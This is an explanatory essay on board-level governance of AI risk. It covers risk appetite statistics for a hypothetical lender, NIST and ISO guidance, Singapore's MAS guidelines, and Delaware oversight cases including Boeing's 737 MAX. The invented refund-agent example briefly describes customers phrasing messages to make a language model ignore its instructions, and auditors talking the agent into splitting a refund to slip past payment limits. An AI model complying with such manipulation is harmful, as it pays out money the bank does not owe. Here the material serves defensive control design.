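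Another random sample would have produced a different count. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n is the sample size. With p = 0.007 and n = 2,000, the standard error is about 0.19 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed rate, from about 0.33% to 1.07%, or roughly 670 to 2,130 people a year. An exact method, which suits small counts better, gives about 0.38% to 1.17%. Both intervals include 0.5%, so the lender cannot tell from this sample whether it has broken its limit.

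The board has to choose in advance how to treat such a result. It could act when the estimate is above 0.5%. It could be more cautious and act when the upper end of the interval is above 0.5%, so management has to show that it is within the limit. Or it could wait for proof of a breach and act only when the whole interval is above 0.5%. The table shows how many wrong refusals in a sample of 2,000 would trigger each rule, and how likely each rule is to trigger at different true error rates.

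| Rule | Wrong refusals needed | True rate 0.3% (600 a year) | True rate 0.5% (1,000) | True rate 0.7% (1,400) | True rate 1.0% (2,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the upper bound | 6 | 55% | 93% | 99% | over 99% |
| Act on the estimate | 11 | 4% | 42% | 82% | 99% |
| Wait for proof of breach | 19 | under 1% | under 1% | 12% | 62% |

With 14 wrong refusals, the lender would act under the first two rules but carry on under the third. The choice of rule changes how much risk the lender takes, even though the board's limit is 1,000 wrong refusals a year under all three. If the lender waits for proof that it has exceeded the limit, it will fail to act 88% of the time when the true total is 1,400 a year, and it becomes more likely than not to act only when the total is above about 1,870. That threshold falls to about 1,070 if it acts on the estimate and about 570 if it acts on the upper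 bound.

The board cannot choose a rule on statistical grounds alone, because the choice depends on which mistake is worse. Acting on the upper bound would often disrupt a lender that wrongs only 600 people a year and is comfortably within its limit. Waiting for proof leaves applicants to bear the risk that the true rate is over the limit. A reasonable compromise would be to order a larger re-check and a report to the board when the estimate exceeds 0.5%, and to restrict the model when the whole interval is above 0.5%.

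If the board waits until the result arrives to decide how to respond, the head of lending will point to 0.33% and the complaints team to 1.07%, and both will be quoting the same interval correctly. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) recommends "if-then" triggers, in which senior officials approve thresholds in advance and crossing one automatically leads to stricter controls or suspension. The framework is designed for public bodies and has not been tested empirically, but its reasoning applies equally to a lender.

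Under the proof rule, a manager who wanted to avoid bad news could also re-check fewer files, because a smaller sample makes a breach harder to establish. In a sample of 500, staff would need to find 8 wrong refusals, a rate of 1.6%, before the whole interval was above the limit. The board should therefore fix the sample size along with the rule.

Sampling only refusals would also help. If the lender refuses a fifth of applicants, only about 400 of the 2,000 sampled decisions are refusals, and re-checking the other 1,600 cannot find a wrongful refusal. If staff instead re-checked 2,000 refusals and found the same proportion to be wrongful, 70 in all, the interval would run from about 0.54% to 0.86% of all applications, and the lender would know it had broken its limit. The work would be much the same, although the lender would need another check for loans it should not have approved.

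The vendor's model is harder to judge. It handles a fifth of applications, so the original sample contains about 400 of its decisions. A model exactly at its limit would produce two wrong refusals among them, and finding one or four would prove very little. The lender therefore needs a large enough sample for each model that has its own limit. Even then, counting works only because wrongful refusals are fairly common. It would not work for a disaster that the lender expected once in fifty years.

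Whatever rule it chooses, the board also needs a human baseline. NIST considers one necessary for any AI system that replaces or assists human decisions, but difficult to establish. Suppose loan officers wrongly declined 0.9% of applicants before the lender had a model. A model that wrongly declined 0.7% would break the limit but still be an improvement, and switching it off would mean another 400 people wrongly declined each year. The right response would be to correct the model or add reviewers. A board that did not know the baseline might well withdraw the model and make things worse.

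### Why accuracy targets are value choices

The board made a moral and commercial choice when it decided to count wrongful refusals, even though the 0.5% limit looks technical. In *The Case for AI Risk Appetite Reviews*, an article for the National Association of Corporate Directors in the United States, Petro similarly argues that decisions about the accuracy of medical AI are governance choices that affect stakeholders, operating costs and reputation.

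Software that looks for cancer in scans, for example, typically calculates a probability of disease and then recommends whether the doctor should investigate further, according to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI. Someone has to choose the probability that triggers further investigation, which might be 80%. A high threshold misses more cancers, and a low one sends more healthy people for tests and perhaps surgery. Some patients would do anything to avoid a missed cancer, while others mainly want to stay out of hospital.

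Suppose that 10,000 people have a scan and 100 of them have cancer. With a high threshold, the software finds 80 of the cancers and raises 100 false alarms. With a lower threshold, it finds 95 and raises 500 false alarms. The software is right for 98.8% of people at the high threshold and about 95% at the lower one. Software that flagged nobody would be right for 99% of people but would miss every cancer.

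A hospital board that asked for the most accurate software would therefore get the program that finds no cancers. The board has to decide whether finding 15 more cancers justifies investigating another 400 healthy people, about 27 for each cancer. Doctors can describe what happens to both groups, and the finance department can work out the cost of the tests, but neither can calculate how many needless biopsies are worth one early diagnosis.

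Lending involves the same kind of conflict. The lender could easily meet its limit on wrongful refusals by approving almost everyone, but this would increase its losses and leave some borrowers with debts they could not repay. So its statement also needs a limit on bad loans. Together, the two limits express how the board weighs turning away a good borrower against making a bad loan.

The board also has to decide who bears the errors. Petro (2025), in *The Right Questions To Ask About AI in the Boardroom*, compares three meanings of fairness in lending, drawing on his experience as a bank director and former chief executive:

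- Consistent scoring: a score means the same thing for every applicant. This favours borrowers with long, well-documented histories.
- Balanced mistakes: errors fall more evenly across groups. This helps people whom earlier scoring overlooked, and the bank pays for it through more defaults.
- Similar treatment: applicants with similar profiles get similar decisions. This works against creditworthy people whose records are incomplete.

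Petro argues that a bank that pursues one of these gives up some of the others. If the board does not choose, a data scientist's tools, a vendor's default settings or a sales team's growth target will determine the trade-off.

The invented lender's error total hides such a choice. Suppose 20,000 of its applicants have short credit histories, and it wrongly declines 600 of them and 400 of the other 180,000. The total of 1,000 errors meets its limit, but the error rate is 3% for people with short histories and about 0.2% for everyone else. The qualitative boundary is meant to catch this difference. By accepting "somewhat higher credit losses", the board has chosen something close to balanced mistakes.

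### What ISO/IEC 38507 and the NIST framework ask of leaders

Two widely used documents address the leaders of any organisation, not only financial ones. ISO/IEC 38507, *Governance implications of the use of artificial intelligence by organizations* (2022), is guidance from two international standards bodies for boards and other governing bodies. It says that a governing body is accountable for everything the organisation does, including decisions made through AI, and cannot delegate that accountability or attribute it to the AI system. Directors who take too little care can face penalties, removal or legal action.

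Under the ISO/IEC standard, boards should consider any planned use of AI when they set their risk appetite, and be willing to change or abandon projects. They should learn about AI in general terms and guide management, which then chooses specific systems. They should pay special attention to the point where a system moves from presenting options to carrying them out. The fictional lender passes that point when it lets a model send refusals that nobody has reviewed.

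The standard also warns that an AI system would need a more precise instruction than "defer credit repayment until after the holidays", which a colleague would understand. The lender's phrase "somewhat higher credit losses" is also too vague. Directors may know roughly what they mean, but the team that configures the model has to enter a figure, and that team will determine the risk appetite if the board does not supply or approve one.

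*Governance of AI by organisations*, by the law firm CMS, reports that the standard also recommends policies on human oversight and training, and ways for users to raise concerns. The standard suggests that an organisation might set up an ethics review board to check whether its AI systems fit its values. This ethics board could advise the lender's directors on the three kinds of fairness, but the directors would remain accountable for the choice.

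NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), which sets out the framework's four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), places responsibility for decisions about AI risk with executive leadership. Under the framework, organisations should determine and document their "risk tolerance", meaning their readiness to bear risk in pursuit of objectives, which is close to risk appetite. Once they understand a system's context and likely effects, they should initially decide whether to go ahead. They should also consider non-AI alternatives and assign responsibility for switching off a system whose performance is inconsistent with its intended use.

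NIST also asks for measures of uncertainty and for a record of any risks that the organisation will not or cannot measure. The lender's leaders should therefore see the full interval, 0.33% to 1.07%, rather than just "0.7%". Before deployment, the organisation should show that the remaining risk does not exceed its tolerance, which is difficult without a rule for inconclusive samples.

Neither document gives a figure for the limit. NIST says it does not prescribe a tolerance because the acceptable level depends on the use, the law and the organisation's priorities. Where no existing guideline applies, it asks organisations to define a "reasonable" tolerance. It also says that development and deployment should stop safely when the risk is unacceptable, for example when severe harm is already occurring. The lender could set its limit at 0.5% or 5% and still follow both documents, provided its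 leaders chose the figure knowingly and took responsibility for it.

NIST is revising its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). According to a notice on the document, the White House told NIST in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation; diversity, equity and inclusion; and climate change. Those deletions alone would not affect the passages on risk tolerance.

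### The objection that risk appetite is a flawed concept

Some risk specialists think boards should not write such statements. Norman Marks, in *Risk Appetite & Common Sense*, rejects the idea that an organisation has an "amount" of risk. Its risks may include injuries to staff, currency movements, broken laws and the loss of key employees, and he sees no sensible way to combine them into one figure. He once advised a charity that sent people into war zones. The chair of its audit committee wanted to know what the charity's risk appetite was and whether the charity had exceeded it. Marks could not see how to add possible deaths in several countries to the possible theft of food supplies, or how the total would help anyone decide when to pull staff out.

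His other main complaint is that risk appetite ignores reward. A person who would not bet $50 to win $50 might gladly bet it to win a million. Someone who would not run across a busy road to save five minutes would do it to help an injured child. Marks concludes that the acceptable risk changes with circumstances, and that a fixed figure set by the board cannot reflect those changes. Ariane Chapelle, in *The missing piece in operational risk appetite*, likewise calls it illogical to set an appetite for operational risk without considering reward. Marshall, Ojiako and Chipulu (2018), in *A Futility, Perversity and Jeopardy Critique of ‘Risk Appetite’*, argue that the concept has received far too little academic criticism given how strongly regulators support it.

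The first complaint largely doesn't apply to the lender's statement, because separate limits need no single total. The lender adds up wrongful refusals across its models, but it never has to add them to data leaks or bad loans. Marks (2022), in *Revisiting the Concept of Risk Appetite*, himself accepts that people need to know the limits on the risks they take, and suggests risk limits and policies with specific numbers. The complaint applies more to the FSB's principles, which call for a maximum level of risk overall as well as for each material risk. A bank can express many of its risks as possible losses of capital, but there is no obvious way to convert wrongful loan refusals into an amount of capital.

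Marks also objects to separate limits, arguing that nobody should base a decision on a single source of risk. Suppose that retraining the lender's model would cut wrongful refusals from 1,400 to 900 but add €3 million in bad loans. The limit on refusals cannot show whether that is worthwhile, but it is only meant to rule out some options. Managers can weigh any factors they like when they choose among the rest. If no option satisfies every limit, the board has to decide which limit to relax.

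Separate limits can still miss harms that add up. Applicants with short credit histories might face more refusals, higher interest rates and slower appeals, with each problem inside its own limit. The FSB asks institutions to consider how risks interact and compound, which requires more than checking each limit separately.

The board considers the potential reward when it sets the limit. The lender accepts 1,000 wrongful refusals because it values fast, cheap decisions, and it should revisit the figure if those benefits change. Between reviews, the limit should not rise with the potential reward, because it would then fail to restrain anyone. The person best placed to argue that a breach is worthwhile is usually the head of lending, whose bonus may depend on the volume of loans. A fixed limit will sometimes block a good opportunity, and the FSB allows for this by letting managers seek approval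 for a higher limit within the overall appetite.

Marks is most persuasive on wording. He calls statements such as "we have a modest appetite for" a given risk vacuous, because no manager can tell how they apply to a particular decision. Petro's sample statement for boards begins with a "moderate appetite" for AI that personalises services, which invites the same criticism. The rest is more useful because it rules out practices that obscure customers' options and accepts lower short-term revenue in return for trust.

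In an earlier article, Marks called risk appetite a "flawed concept" but accepted that many organisations have to use it, and he praised the FSB for asking auditors to check whether it works in practice. Marks would ask whether the people who take risks have the guidance they need to keep those risks at a level the board accepts, and whether managers are taking too little risk. At the invented lender, an auditor could ask the manager of the vendor's model what its limit is, how close it is to that limit, and what happened after the last warning.

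## Singapore's 2026 guidelines for financial firms: enforcing the board's limits

A board's limit on AI errors takes effect only when other people turn it into approvals, software settings and the power to refuse. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on this work on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all AI technologies, including generative AI and AI agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline of the rules, *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

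MAS expects the board and senior management to oversee AI risks effectively, with clear accountability. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that this includes setting a clear risk appetite, along with frameworks, policies and procedures. *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (Xinhua, 2026) adds that firms should manage risks throughout a system's life, as well as the risks of third-party AI. Firms can do all this in proportion to the risk, and MAS lets each firm assess how best to meet the expectations.

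MAS guidelines are not law, so a firm that ignores them commits no offence and pays no fine. But MAS can consider the firm's conduct when it assesses how risky the firm is. The pressure to comply therefore comes mainly from supervisors, who can ask a bank to explain its conduct.

Firms can introduce the guidelines in two stages:

- from 7 October 2027, Sections 3 and 4, on oversight and risk management systems;
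- by 7 October 2028, Sections 5 and 6, on controls over a system's life cycle and on the firm's capability.

The order makes sense, because a bank cannot test systems it does not know it has. But it also means a bank could have a complete list of its riskiest AI systems for a year before MAS expects the full controls on them.

MAS consulted on a draft between November 2025 and January 2026. Tan reported "strong support" among respondents for an approach based on principles and proportionate to risk. In its reply to the consultation, ASIFMA (2026), a trade association for securities firms in Asia, strongly supported MAS's objective. Firms have a reason to like an approach that lets them choose their own controls, so their support is weak evidence that it will work.

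Project MindForge, which MAS launched in mid-2023 according to a press release on Mondo Visione, brought together 24 banks, insurers, capital market firms and others. In March 2026 the group published a toolkit to accompany the draft guidelines. Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook* describes the toolkit's executive handbook as guidance for firms at different levels of experience with AI. A longer handbook on putting the guidelines into practice follows the draft's structure and includes case studies from the participating firms, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management*. The toolkit predates the final guidelines by more than six months, so firms using it need to check it against the final text.

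### A refund agent enters the inventory

In this invented example, the head of customer service at a bank in Singapore proposes in November 2027 that an AI agent answer cardholders' questions and refund late fees and duplicate charges. The agent would run on a vendor's language model. The bank receives 12,000 refund requests a month and pays 10,000 of them, at an average of S$30 each. Clerks now do this work, and they pay about 2% of refunds in error.

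The agent needs an entry in the bank's inventory of AI systems. MAS's 2025 draft called for an accurate and comprehensive inventory of every AI use in the firm, according to Chambers' *Fintech 2026* (2026), a legal guide. The bank's entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Answer cardholders' questions; refund late fees and duplicate charges |
| Owner | Head of customer service |
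| Supplier | An outside vendor, which can update the model |
| Permissions | Read card transactions; request refunds |
| Risk rating | High |
| Approval | Executive risk committee, until 31 December 2028 |
| Who can pause it | The duty supervisor, at any hour |
| Fallback | Fifteen trained clerks |

With this entry, the bank carries out senior management's decision that every AI system in operation must have a named person who answers for it. The easiest way to evade that decision is to leave a tool out of the inventory. For example, a complaints team could buy a chatbot subscription, paste in customers' letters and follow the chatbot's advice on refunds, and the payment records would show only that clerks had issued them.

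The bank can look for such tools in expense claims and network traffic. It can also have the payment system reject requests from any program that lacks an inventory number, although this would not catch a clerk who types in a chatbot's answer. Quick registration probably helps more than either measure, because staff who have to wait two months to register a translation tool will learn to avoid the inventory.

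### The risk rating

The bank then rates the agent to determine how much scrutiny it will receive. The 2025 draft proposed judging how material an AI use is by its impact, complexity and reliance. Chambers explains impact as the potential consequence if the AI fails or someone misuses it. Complexity comes partly from the technology, and reliance is roughly how much the firm depends on the system.

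The invented bank scores each of these dimensions from 1 to 3. It gives the agent 2 for impact, because each refund is small but thousands of customers are affected. It gives the agent 3 for complexity, because nobody at the bank can fully explain the vendor's model, and 3 for reliance, because the agent pays most refunds without review. The bank uses the highest score as the overall rating, so the agent is high-risk.

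The rating determines where the bank's testers and risk staff spend their time. A manager who wanted fewer checks could describe the agent as a tool that "assists" clerks and lower its reliance score to 1. If the bank averaged the scores, the rating would fall from 2.7 to 2, or medium risk. If it used the highest score, the rating would stay at 3 because of the agent's complexity. The manager could also register the agent as two systems, one that talks to customers and one that requests refunds, and argue that neither is dangerous by itself. The risk team should therefore set the final rating, and it should give a single rating to systems that work together.

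### The approval gate

A high rating sends the proposal to the executive risk committee, which decides whether the bank should use the agent. Before the meeting, testers give the agent 1,000 old requests with known answers, and a separate team tries to talk it into paying refunds that the bank does not owe. In January 2028 the committee approves a pilot with a tenth of cardholders. After reviewing the results, it allows the agent to serve all cardholders from March.

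Teams can also use a pilot to avoid approval. Without the committee's maximum, customer service could have expanded the pilot from a tenth of cardholders to half and then to all of them, while still calling it a pilot. The bank prevents this by enforcing the maximum in software, and only the risk team can raise it.

The committee also has to consider the vendor. Under the final guidelines, firms are accountable for the AI they use in their services even if a third party develops, operates or provides it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). The bank has to answer to customers and MAS for the vendor's errors, so it needs a contract that gives it records of the agent's actions, notice of every update and enough time to test the new version. The vendor may refuse these terms, especially if the bank is a small customer.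 The committee then has to decide whether to use the agent without them. If it does, it should record that decision as a risk the bank has accepted.

### Limits written into software

Out of the board's total for payments made in error, senior management gives the agent a limit of S$10,000 a month. Staff can measure such errors only afterwards, by re-checking refunds. The software limits apply before the money leaves:

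| Limit | Setting | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Single refund | S$100 | Prevent one large mistake |
| One customer, per month | S$200 | Stop the agent from splitting a large refund into small ones |
| All refunds, in any hour | S$1,500 | Slow the losses until someone can respond |
| Destination | The card or account that paid the charge | Keep refunds away from fraudsters |
| Permissions | Refunds only | Prevent changes to accounts and credit limits |

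The bank enforces these limits in a separate program rather than relying on instructions to the agent. A language model receives both its instructions and the customer's messages as text, so a customer may find wording that makes it ignore an instruction. To issue a refund, the agent must send the program a request with the customer, the charge and the amount. The program checks the request against the limits, then pays it, sends it to a clerk or rejects it, and records the result. If a customer gets the agent to offer S$5,000, the program still pays at most S$100 without a clerk's approval.

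MAS and industry participants have published a white paper on this stage, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime*. It addresses how firms should authorise an agent's actions, when to bring in human oversight and what to record for each decision, according to WongPartnership's *MAS publishes industry white paper on safeguards for AI agents*. CNA's *MAS proposes framework on safeguards for AI agents in financial services* (2026) reported that agents in areas such as wealth management could soon face more safety checks before they carry out a task.

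Speed is the main argument for automatic limits. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board warned that autonomous AI brings risks that can "materialise at great speed" (*Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*, The Business Times, 2026). If a phrase that tricks the refund agent spread online at two in the morning, and the only limit were S$100 per refund, the bank could lose S$360,000 in an hour at one refund a second. With the hourly limit, it would lose at most S$3,000 if the duty supervisor took two hours to pause the agent.

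Normal refunds average about S$420 an hour, so the hourly limit leaves room for busy periods, but it does not guarantee that the bank stays within its monthly limit. An attack that nobody noticed for a full day could cost S$36,000, so the bank still needs a supervisor on call day and night.

These settings put into effect management's decision about how much the agent may do alone. Anyone who can edit them can change that decision, for example by raising the S$100 limit to clear a backlog. The bank therefore requires two people, one of them from the risk team, to approve each change, and sends the chief risk officer a monthly list of changes. Customer service could still evade the limits by having clerks approve everything sent to them, so the bank also measures how often clerks disagree with the agent.

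### The warning and the escalation

Customers rarely complain about a refund they were not owed, so the firm would learn very little from complaints about payments made in error. Each month, experienced staff re-check a random sample of 500 refunds. In March they find 8 errors, or 1.6%. At that rate, about S$4,800 would be paid in error across 10,000 refunds averaging S$30. The agent appears to be doing slightly better than the clerks it replaced.

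The vendor updates its model in late April. In May, staff find 14 errors, for an estimate of S$8,400, which is above the warning level of S$8,000. The head of customer service has to tell the risk team within one working day and explain the increase within ten working days. In June, staff find 19 errors, for an estimate of S$11,400, which exceeds the limit. The board has decided in advance that the bank will act on the estimate despite the small sample.

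The escalation rules determine who must hear bad news and how soon, but they are easy to evade without lying. Customer service could remove doubtful refunds from the count by reclassifying them as "gestures of goodwill", or spend three weeks disputing individual files while the agent kept paying. The bank guards against this by having the risk team define what counts as an error and draw the sample. The reporting deadline also runs from the first estimate, and any corrections follow later.

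### The risk team blocks the larger refunds

The June figure goes to the chief risk officer. The officer's team is part of the second line, which checks and challenges the business. It blocks the agent from paying refunds above S$50 and sends those refunds to the clerks. The agent can still answer questions and pay smaller refunds.

The team can do this quickly because it has its own access to the limits program. If it had to ask customer service's engineers, it would need the cooperation of the people it wanted to stop. Senior management gave the team the power to restrict the agent so that someone with no bonus at stake could act before everyone agreed on the cause of the errors.

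The head of customer service can appeal to the chief executive to lift the block. The bank requires the chief executive to give written reasons for the decision and report it to the board's risk committee. A less visible problem is that a risk team may stop using its power after a few unpleasant arguments. The board could ask how many systems the team has blocked or restricted in the past year. If the answer is none, it should ask which systems the team came closest to blocking or restricting.

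### An exception with an expiry date

Because of the block, the clerks fall behind, and customers with larger claims wait nine days for money that most of them are owed. The head of customer service asks for an exception, and the chief risk officer agrees to let the agent resume refunding duplicate charges of up to S$100 until 31 July. The request is reasonable because duplicate charges are easier to verify than disputed late fees.

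The exception implements a decision to accept more risk for a stated reason and a limited time. Its expiry date is part of the software setting, so the limit returns to S$50 unless someone acts. Without an expiry date, the limit would return to S$50 only if someone remembered the exception and was willing to reopen the argument.

But people can renew exceptions. On 31 July the vendor promises a correction within weeks, and the chief risk officer extends the exception to 31 August. Repeated extensions turn a temporary limit into a permanent one, even though each may be defensible by itself. The bank therefore allows one renewal, and only the board's risk committee can approve any more.

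Exceptions can also pile up across systems. If ten agents were each allowed to exceed their monthly limits by S$2,000, the bank would have accepted another S$20,000 a month in errors, but no single exception would look large enough to mention to the board. The chief risk officer should add up all open exceptions and count them against the total the board approved.

### The audit and the shutdown

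In September, internal audit tests whether the controls work. The auditors use a test account to ask for a refund of S$101, and the program rejects it. They then persuade the agent to split a refund of S$250 into payments of S$100, S$100 and S$50. Now that the exception has ended, the program sends both S$100 payments to a clerk, who approves them without noticing the pattern. The program rejects the S$50 payment because the customer has reached the monthly limit of S$200.

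The auditors also re-check the August sample and find 21 errors, which implies S$12,600. The vendor's correction has not arrived. They discover from expense claims that the complaints team has been paying for an unregistered chatbot since spring, so another AI system helped produce some of the "human" refunds in the bank's comparison.

The board relies on the audit to check what management has told it. Management could weaken that check by steering the auditors towards documents, which would show only that the bank had an inventory, a committee and a set of limits. It could also agree with every finding and later postpone the deadlines for correcting them. The auditors therefore need to attempt forbidden transactions themselves and report overdue corrections to the board.

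The executive risk committee withdraws the agent on 29 September. The agent's error rate is now 4.2%, about twice the clerks' old rate, and the bank cannot return to the earlier version of the model. Staff revoke the agent's access to the payment system, decide what to do with pending refunds, keep the records and mark the inventory entry as withdrawn. The clerks take over the next morning.

This last step depends on whether the bank decided months earlier to keep enough clerks. If one clerk can handle 800 requests a month, the bank needs 15 clerks for 12,000 requests. If it had dismissed them in April to save money, it could still stop the agent, but doing so would leave thousands of customers without an answer. Managers can make a system practically impossible to stop by removing the alternative. The bank could check that it still has an alternative by running without the agent for a day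 every few months.

Customer service could also bring the same agent back under a new name, or call the withdrawal a pause and resume using the agent once the board had stopped paying attention. The bank therefore treats any return as a new proposal that needs a new rating and approval.

The agent runs from January to September 2028, entirely between MAS's two dates. MAS would already expect board oversight and systems for managing AI risk, but its expectations for life cycle controls would begin eight days after the shutdown. A bank that waited until the second date to adopt these controls could have run the same agent with far fewer checks.

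### The United States leaves agents out of its model guidance

For 15 years, American banks followed *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which the Federal Reserve calls SR 11-7. It defined a model as a quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default. It asked banks to keep an inventory of their models and have independent people challenge them. Boards had to make sure that model risk stayed within their tolerance.

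SR 11-7 also described two of the powers that the invented bank gives its risk team. Control staff were supposed to have authority to restrict the use of models. They could also temporarily exempt a model from validation, or independent testing, if other controls applied, such as a deadline for finishing the tests and limits on use in the meantime.

On 17 April 2026, new guidance called SR 26-2 replaced SR 11-7. It excludes generative and agentic AI, so if an American bank used the same agent to refund late fees, SR 26-2 would not cover the agent. It would cover the bank's formula for predicting late payments. The bank would still have to obey consumer protection law and run its business safely when using the agent.

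There is a reasonable case for the exclusion. A bank can't check a conversation with a customer the way it checks predicted defaults against actual ones, because the conversation has no single correct answer. A vendor can also change its model faster than a bank can complete a traditional validation. Applying rules written for older models to agents could create a lot of paperwork without making the agents safer, and regulators might find those rules hard to withdraw later.

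The argument is weaker for the parts of an agent's work whose results a bank can count. Staff can usually find out within days whether a refund was owed, while a loan may take years to default. Controls such as an inventory entry, a named owner and a payment limit also do not depend on how the technology works. The exclusion could even encourage banks to replace a conventional model with a generative one that receives less scrutiny.

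MAS's guidelines cover all AI, which avoids arguments about whether a system counts as a model. Firms and supervisors will argue about risk ratings instead, because a firm that applies controls in proportion to risk can reduce them by rating the risk low. Broad principles are also harder for a supervisor to enforce than a specific rule. Still, Singapore's choice seems better suited to human command, since a board can hardly decide how much risk to accept from systems that its managers have not had to list.

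Tan reported that MAS intends to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance on AI agents would be useful. On 19 November 2026, MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, made safe AI agents one of the two main subjects of a speech, *Advancing the Future of Finance* (Chia, 2026).

Two days earlier, Ravi Menon, a former head of MAS, had asked why anyone would give an AI agent "looser boundaries than a seasoned portfolio manager" (Tan, 2026). That standard is a useful minimum, but an agent with the same limits as a person could still do more damage. A clerk who handles 40 requests a day and may refund S$100 on each can lose at most S$4,000 a day. The invented bank's agent handles 400 requests a day, so the same limit per refund would let it lose S$40,000. A clerk might also stop and ask a colleague after hearing the same story from a tenth stranger. An agent therefore needs tighter limits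 than the person it replaces, or a limit on its total payments as well as on each one.

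## Boeing's board and the legal duty to oversee a critical risk

Shareholders can also sue directors who neglect a serious risk. In Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, they can do so on the company's behalf in a derivative suit, and any damages go to the company.

One such suit concerned Boeing's 737 MAX, an airliner whose flight-control software contributed to two fatal crashes. The case is only an analogy for AI, because the software followed fixed rules written by engineers and did not learn from data. But it is a detailed example of what a court expects a board to do about a product that can kill people.

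### The Caremark duty

Caremark, a health care company, had consulting and research contracts with doctors, some of whom referred patients to it. Federal prosecutors alleged that some of its payments were illegal kickbacks. The company pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250 million in total. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to supervise the company's employees.

*In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (Allen, 1996) distinguishes losses caused by a board's decision from losses that occur because the board never considered the matter. Directors are not liable for a decision if they used a rational process or tried in good faith to serve the company, even if a judge thinks the decision "stupid" or "egregious". Allen reasoned that investors who spread their money across many companies benefit when directors take risks, and that directors would avoid risky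 projects if judges could punish them for bad luck.

Inaction was harder to assess. Under a 1963 ruling, directors did not need a "corporate system of espionage" to look for wrongdoing they had no reason to suspect. Allen read it narrowly. Caremark had about 7,000 employees and ninety branches, and directors cannot supervise a company like that unless information reaches them. He concluded that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has an adequate information and reporting system. The system should give managers and the board timely, accurate information about legal compliance and business performance. The board decides how detailed the system should be.

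Caremark's directors would probably have won. They had an ethics committee, an internal audit plan and legal advice that the contracts were lawful. Allen approved a settlement that required no payment from them, and called the shareholders' theory "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law".

Delaware's Supreme Court adopted the duty in *Stone v. Ritter* in 2006. Directors breach it if they make no attempt to set up a reporting system, or if they have one and consciously ignore its warnings. Either failure counts as bad faith, which is a breach of the duty of loyalty. A company's charter can protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty. The bad-faith requirement makes the claim hard to prove, since a board that tried to oversee a risk and did it badly has usually not acted in bad faith.

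### The ice cream company whose board heard only good news

Blue Bell Creameries made only ice cream. In 2015 an outbreak of listeria bacteria killed three people. The company recalled all its products, closed every plant and laid off more than a third of its workers.

According to the complaint in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019), inspectors had found problems at the plants since 2009, and the company had five positive tests for listeria in 2013 and ten in 2014. Managers knew about these results, but the board's minutes contain no sign that the directors did. In September 2014, the directors heard that a recent outside sanitation audit "went well". On 19 February 2015, swabs from the Texas plant tested positive, and the board met without discussing listeria. The recall began four days later.

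A lower court dismissed the claim against the directors, reasoning that Blue Bell had safety controls and that the shareholder's real complaint was that those controls had failed. The Supreme Court reversed because the board itself had no system for overseeing food safety. It had no food safety committee, no regular time for the subject in meetings, and no rule requiring management to pass on important safety reports. Strine's opinion described food safety as "essential and mission critical". The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *A Director’s Duty of Oversight after Marchand in “Caremark” Case* (2022) quotes that passage and advises boards to design their monitoring around their company's particular risks.

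The courts also had to decide whether Blue Bell's directors were independent. A board normally decides whether its company should sue, so shareholders who want to sue on the company's behalf must show that a majority of directors could not decide impartially. For the claim against Blue Bell's executives, the shareholder needed eight directors who could not be impartial, and the lower court had found seven. The Supreme Court counted a former finance chief as the eighth because he owed his career to the chief executive's family, which had also led a campaign that raised over $450,000 to name a university building after him. A board full of the chief executive's friends may be unlikely to stop a product even if it has the authority to.

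### What Boeing's directors did not see

The 737 MAX tended to pitch its nose up because of where Boeing had placed its engines. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to correct this. A sensor measured the angle at which the wing met the air. When the angle seemed too steep, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down.

MCAS relied on a single sensor, so one faulty reading could make it push down the nose of a plane that was flying normally, and do so again after the pilots had pulled it back up. The pilots were supposed to be a safeguard, and could in principle switch off the motor that MCAS used, but Boeing had not mentioned the software in their manuals and they did not know it existed.

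Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people, and regulators grounded the model for 20 months (Carrier Management, 2021). Two pension funds, from New York State and Colorado, sued Boeing's directors after using a Delaware law on shareholder access to company records to obtain more than 630,000 pages of documents.

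In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn refused to dismiss the claim against the directors. At that stage, a judge accepts a complaint's well-supported allegations and draws reasonable inferences in the plaintiffs' favour. On that basis, Zurn concluded that the board had lacked the same structures as Blue Bell's:

- Committee: no board committee was directly responsible for airplane safety. The audit committee dealt with risk, but its work did not extend to the safety of the planes.
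- Agenda: the board did not discuss airplane safety regularly. It discussed the 737 MAX often, but mainly its production schedule, cost and sales.
- Reporting line: nothing required management to report on safety to the board. The chief executive decided what to report, and usually sent good news or information about strategy.

Employees had complained to managers about safety, but the complaints did not reach the directors. Boeing had safety procedures at lower levels, and the Federal Aviation Administration regulated its planes. As in *Marchand*, neither could replace a system for informing the board.

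The claim also survived on a second ground, that the directors had ignored a warning. According to the Delaware Court of Chancery, they treated the Lion Air crash largely as a public relations and legal problem. They first discussed it together more than three weeks later, on an optional telephone call. In February 2019, a month before the second crash, they decided to postpone an internal investigation.

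The pension funds still had to show bad faith, which requires evidence of what the directors knew. Some of it came from David Calhoun, the board's lead director, who told journalists after the second crash that the board had responded quickly to the first one and had considered grounding the plane. Boeing's records contradicted this. Zurn inferred that the directors had known what they should have been doing.

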